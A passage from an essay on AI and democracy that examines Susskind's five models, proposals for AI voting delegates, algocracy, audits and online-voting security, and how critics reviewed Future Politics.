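César Hidalgo, a co-author of the Brazilian study, proposed personal voting agents in a TED talk in 2018, the year Susskind's book appeared. Each citizen would train a bot, and the bots would negotiate with one another to design and approve laws. The bots could reduce the role of human politicians or replace them. This goes beyond Domingos's idea as Susskind presents it, because the bots would write the proposals as well as vote on them.

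Lavi proposes a similar delegate for every citizen in *One Person, One Bot*. The owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on particular questions. Lavi responds to the risk to the secret ballot by arguing that people now care less about political privacy and may need it less once power is widely distributed. This answer is weak because a nurse may still want to hide her vote on hospital policy from her manager, and a delegate that can vote for her must hold a detailed record of her political views.

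Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders are more cautious in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. Their proxy would start by giving advice and would ask its owner whenever it could not confidently work out her position. She could correct its guesses and learn how far to trust it. They regard automatic voting as far more speculative and, for now, want technology that increases civic engagement. They also suggest that proxies could speak for children, animals and future generations, none of whom can check whether a proxy represents them properly.

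### What citizens would lose

Mill and Aristotle valued participation for its effect on citizens, and on that view even a perfect delegate would deprive citizens of something. Schneier and Sanders add that people form their preferences through education, discussion and debate. If citizens came to accept an AI's account of what they believe, they might lose any conviction of their own. *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues more broadly that fitting government to what AI can do discounts what people gain from the slow and difficult work of democracy.

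The best reply is that most citizens do very little of this work now. A delegate that asked a resident two good questions a week about the hospital might make her think about it more than any election has. Much would depend on whether she answered, and busy people will often tell the delegate to decide for itself. The town could require residents to confirm their votes on large matters, such as the hospital's closure, and leave parking charges to the delegates.

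Lechterman's objection about deliberation is harder to meet. He notes that many democratic theorists think people need to exchange reasons in public to develop and test their preferences, and that both data democracy and Hidalgo's scheme neglect this. Hidalgo's bots would negotiate, and might find a compromise that the residents had missed. But the neighbour who wants closure would never have to listen to the resident who cannot drive explain her situation, or answer her.

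### Control and explanation

Susskind told the Carnegie Council that, whichever system people choose, those who control the most powerful technologies will increasingly control everyone else. Suppose one company supplied 6,000 of the town's delegates. If an update changed 600 of their votes from "keep" to "close", perhaps without the company intending it, a vote of 5,500 to 4,500 to keep the hospital would become a vote of 5,100 to 4,900 to close it.

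Gudiño and colleagues argue that competition between suppliers reduces the danger, because citizens can switch to another model. This works only if citizens notice that something is wrong. Susskind discusses algorithmic audits, in which a trusted third party examines a system without publishing its code and certifies that it meets a standard. An audit could catch the 600 changed votes if the auditor was independent and tested each update. Lavi also identifies a political obstacle, which is that leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own power to it. She admits this is close to a paradox.

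Susskind writes in the Berggruen essay that if even a system's engineers cannot explain its decisions, there is a strong principled argument for keeping it out of public administration altogether. He does not say whether this argument also rules out AI democracy.

Susskind's principle plainly applies to AI officials, because a system that allocates ambulances or refuses a benefit exercises power over other people, and they are entitled to reasons. It should also apply to data democracy if a council relies on an inscrutable profile of public opinion to close a hospital. Voting is different, because a citizen in a secret ballot owes nobody an explanation. An AI delegate that votes for her might not owe the public one either, but she needs to know why it voted as it did to tell whether it followed her instructions. Language models can produce a plausible reason for every vote, but it may not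 be the actual reason. Susskind's principle therefore leaves room for AI systems that give advice or cast votes the citizen can check. It counts heavily against a system that votes thousands of times a day and gives her no effective way to review its votes.

### Would better results make democracy obsolete?

Lechterman goes further and imagines an "algocracy", government by an AI that makes its own judgements about justice and the common good. It would consider citizens' preferences without being bound by them. He argues that if democracy is valuable only because it produces good results, and the AI reliably produced better ones, people would be morally obliged to hand over power.

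Some philosophers value democracy because it treats citizens as equals. Lechterman thinks even this defence may fail, because a machine that stands outside society need not place any citizen above another. He finds self-determination a more promising defence, because people may feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, however good those laws are. He leaves open how much this should count against a large reduction in injustice.

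The argument from results also shares the weakness of Susskind's cancer analogy, because people must first agree on which results are better. An algocrat could choose between better surgery for some patients and a shorter journey for others, but residents who weighed the two differently would have no reason to think its choice was better just because it was better informed.

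## How critics judged the models

Most reviewers of *Future Politics* said little about the five models. Only two of the 20 chapters in Oxford University Press's contents list are about democracy, and reviewers were more interested in what Susskind said about power and the big technology companies.

Jamie Bartlett, who wrote *The People vs Tech*, praised these chapters most warmly. In the Catholic Herald's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind, OUP, 544pp, £20*, he called the chapters on new forms of democracy "excellent", but he gave them only one sentence. Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's finance minister, also gave them one sentence in his *Irish Times* review. He listed direct, deliberative and data democracy as "new concepts", although direct democracy is about 2,500 years old, and did not assess any of them. Clara Hendrickson, in *Boston Review*, and the critic Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters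 Review's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*, left out the models. General praise for the book is therefore weak evidence of what critics thought of the models. When Patrikarakos calls the book "rigorous and thoughtful" in *Digital Dystopia?*, he is describing its whole treatment of technology and politics.

Bartlett argues for new forms of democracy by pointing to the US Senate's questioning of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, which he considered pointless because each senator had only a few minutes. Most of the models wouldn't obviously help with this, because they are about how a people makes decisions, and the senators were trying to get a powerful man to answer questions. Daily votes by phone would not have helped, but a citizens' jury with three weeks and the right to call witnesses might have done better.

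### Are the five names useful?

In *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*, the blogger quippe (2019) found the democracy chapters fascinating but the terminology redundant. A popular science blogger thought Susskind had defined the five terms "pointlessly" and compared them to the jargon of business books, but he found the material on how democracy could change interesting.

Most of the vocabulary is older than Susskind's book. The political scientist Joseph Bessette wrote about "deliberative democracy" in 1980, and Beth Noveck published *Wiki Government* in 2009. "Data democracy" and "AI democracy" are less familiar terms, and it is useful to keep them separate. Varghese groups the two models together and says that AI systems write "the script of freedom" in both. That is a fair worry about an AI that makes laws, but it doesn't describe a council that studies bus-card records and then decides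 for itself. Opponents of the two models would also need different laws, because someone who dislikes data democracy may want control over her records, while someone who dislikes AI democracy may want a person to cast the vote.

The models' names are misleading if they suggest five rival systems, because a town could discuss its hospital, draft a plan online and vote on it in the same month.

### Security and feasibility

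More seriously, quippe complains that Susskind says too little about how someone could hack or manipulate each form of democracy. Susskind writes a lot about the manipulation of opinion through bots and perception-control, but protecting the vote count is a separate problem. If malware on residents' phones changed 300 votes on the hospital, the result could be wrong even after a fair debate. The secret ballot would make the error hard to find, since officials could not check with the voters.

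In March 2019, a month before quippe's review appeared, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported a flaw in Swiss Post's new online voting system. Swiss citizens vote on policies several times a year, so this was close to direct democracy by app. The flaw would have let someone inside the system alter votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was correct. Swiss Post redesigned the system, and some cantons began trials of the new version in 2023. The researchers found the flaw by reading the code, which supports Susskind's case for independent audits. The flaw also supports quippe's point, because readers need to know about such risks before deciding whether voting by phone is a good idea.

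Other critics doubted Susskind's forecasts. Donoghue calls projecting technology into the future "doomed to failure", though he concedes that studying the failures might help people avoid the worst outcomes. The popular-science blogger thinks Susskind underestimates how slowly people adopt inventions that already work. Estonia's experience supports this view. The country introduced online voting in 2005, but online votes did not make up a majority in a parliamentary election until 2023, and Estonians were still choosing representatives. This criticism weakens the book's predictions more than its models, because Susskind presents the models mainly as possibilities.

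### Is older theory enough?

Susskind argues that the political theory of the late twentieth century is inadequate for the digital lifeworld. Rogan (2019), in *How to survive in a world run by machines*, doubts that the change is so great. The sociologist Max Weber worried a century ago that rational rules and bureaucracy were crowding out human judgement, and Rogan sees the car that won't break the speed limit as another example of this. He also thinks old-fashioned competition policy might be enough to restrain the technology companies. If Google and Facebook are almost the only buyers of people's data, they can keep its price low, and regulators have dealt with dominant buyers before.

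Rogan's one paragraph on democracy mentions voting apps, AI decision-making and governments that could consult people "thousands of times each day". He does not test older theory against these ideas, but it applies to them quite well. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his own judgement, not simple obedience to their instructions. The same question arises for an AI delegate when a resident's instructions conflict with her interests. Burke's voters could follow what he said and did in parliament, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest for his seat when he saw that he would lose. Citizens could not follow thousands of votes a day, so theorists would have to work out what accountability means at that speed.

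Hendrickson quotes Susskind's reply on competition policy, that antitrust law is "structured by reference to markets, not forms of power". If regulators split a social network into three companies, advertisers might get better prices while all three kept ranking the town's debate by clicks. Hendrickson's own view is closer to Rogan's. She argues that much of the harm comes from business models, not the technology itself. In her example, YouTube's autoplay function leads viewers to extremist videos because the company sells their attention to advertisers. Susskind also blames clicks and advertising revenue, so they may disagree less than they seem to. If Hendrickson is right, a forum with different funding could host a better debate using much the same software.

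Rogan also objects to Susskind's view that the difference between narrow and general AI hardly matters, and thinks it may matter more than anything else. He argues that as long as each system does one job, it can take over routine work, and its limits will remind people of what they do well, such as understanding context. Susskind answers that enough narrow systems behind one interface could give "the impression of general intelligence", and that narrow systems will be hard enough to handle anyway.

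Susskind and Rogan were each partly right. Susskind's point holds for public debate, but AI democracy depends much more on general-purpose systems. A resident with one tool to read a hospital's budget and another to predict ambulance times would have to weigh the results herself. A general-purpose model can read a plan for the hospital, argue about it and recommend a vote, which leaves her much less to do. Rogan's optimism depended on AI remaining specialised, which it has not.

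### Is the threat new?

Denyse O'Leary's Mind Matters article responds only to an excerpt from the book. Drawing on 45 years in the news business, she argues that deliberate falsehood is no more common than it used to be, and that the internet has weakened the old gatekeepers. She writes that in the 1960s the media could bury a story such as the Kennedy brothers' alleged affairs with Marilyn Monroe. When the CBS presenter Dan Rather ran a probably false story during the 2004 presidential campaign, bloggers exposed it within hours.

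The Kennedy example supports Susskind's argument because it shows how much power lies in keeping something off the agenda. O'Leary disagrees with him mainly about who has that power now, and the Rather case is good evidence that the internet can spread it more widely. But the bloggers could check the story because CBS had broadcast it to everyone. If the developer who wants the hospital's land sends 50 versions of a claim to 50 groups of residents, a critic may never see the version that needs correcting.

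Susskind's sense of danger also startled O'Leary, because North America had not had a civil war since 1865. A little over two years after her article, a crowd stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result of a presidential election. The attack makes her confidence harder to share, though it doesn't prove that technology was to blame.

O'Leary's other objection is to handing politics over to machines. In the excerpt, Susskind recalls that the Hebrews lived under God's rule, the Greeks consulted oracles and the Romans looked to the stars, then asks how far people would go to find a government that really represents them. O'Leary takes this as enthusiasm. Her objection to AI democracy is a good one, but Susskind shares some of it. He makes a similar comparison in a more worried tone in his essay for the Berggruen Institute, where he writes that modern states had replaced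 divine authority with rational analysis and public reason, and that trusting systems whose workings people don't understand would be partly a "reversion".

### States, nature and social conflict

Richard Coughlin, who reviewed *Future Politics* for E-International Relations in February 2019, found the book compelling but thought it left out a lot of politics. He argued that it says too little about relations between states, although digital systems depend on satellites, and states are developing weapons that could destroy those satellites. It also has no account of nature, although the digital economy consumes resources. Susskind addresses his reader as a general "you", but Coughlin thinks political change also comes from particular groups in long-standing conflicts.

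His points about states and nature raise a problem that none of the five models solves, which is how to determine who should have a say. Suppose the town's waste pollutes a river that flows into another country. The town's decisions affect the families downstream, but an app, a wiki or an AI delegate gives them no voice unless someone first agrees to include them. Susskind could fairly answer that every theory of democracy has this problem.

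Susskind has a weaker answer on social conflict. In a passage that Hendrickson quotes, he attributes many of the problems the book describes to "the choices of individuals", which is close to the outlook Coughlin criticises. A hospital porter and the developer have opposed interests, not just different choices, and the developer has far more money to spend on the argument.

Coughlin also finds some hope in Susskind's prediction that technology will eliminate many jobs. As work becomes less central, people may come to see themselves more as political beings. They would also have more time to read about the policies they vote on, which direct and wiki democracy badly need. But in the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and found that the unemployed villagers borrowed fewer library books than before and took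 less part in politics, despite having plenty of time. The villagers were also very poor, so people who kept a decent income might behave differently.

### Are the remedies too thin?

Varghese thinks the book has become more relevant since 2018, but says its main weakness is its thin prescriptions. Susskind's two broad remedies are transparency and a new separation of powers, which would stop any one company or state from monopolising digital power. Varghese asks how anyone can make an algorithm transparent when it is too complex for people to understand, and who could enforce the separation against companies that operate across borders. quippe likes Susskind's idea of a regulator for algorithms, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, but thinks he pays too little attention to how hard technology companies would lobby against it.

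These criticisms concern the book's last part, not the democracy chapters. Susskind also says in the book, as Hendrickson reports, that it "isn't intended to offer specific regulatory proposals". That is a reasonable defence for a work of theory, but only a partial one for the models, because some are hard to judge without the details. For example, whether a town should allow AI delegates depends partly on who would inspect them and what would happen to the votes if one proved faulty.

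Varghese's questions are easier to answer than he suggests. An auditor can give a delegate a thousand test cases and check whether it follows its owner's instructions, without understanding every calculation inside it. States can also act together. The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, wherever they are based.

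### Does Susskind recommend wiki democracy?

Varghese thinks so, but Coughlin gives this reading only slight support. Coughlin writes that wiki democracy "could revive direct democracy", which is only a possibility, and describes the book as considering what might be done. The pages he cites for digital direct democracy, 117–57, also come long before the chapters on democracy.

Susskind does not commit to one model in his interviews and essays. He told the Carnegie Council that it would be naïve to assume the present system is "the last and best form" of democracy. After listing some alternatives, he said that many listeners would be horrified but that "that's a debate we're going to have to have". If he had already settled on wiki democracy, he would probably have said so then. He also warned in the Berggruen Institute essay that more democracy is not always better, which would be an odd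 thing for an advocate of wiki democracy to write.

O'Leary's reading adds to the doubt, because she thinks Susskind is drawn to government by machines, while Varghese thinks he wants citizens to write the laws as a defence against it. Susskind tends to argue for an idea as persuasively as he can before he raises doubts, so a reader can easily mistake the argument for his own opinion. The simplest explanation for the two readings is that he recommends neither model.

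Varghese may be extending the digital republicanism that Susskind recommends, which is closer to wiki democracy than to data democracy. But someone could want residents to help write the rules for AI delegates and still want an elected council to decide whether a hospital closes. Susskind later supported citizens' juries as a supplement to legislatures, which fits this more modest position.
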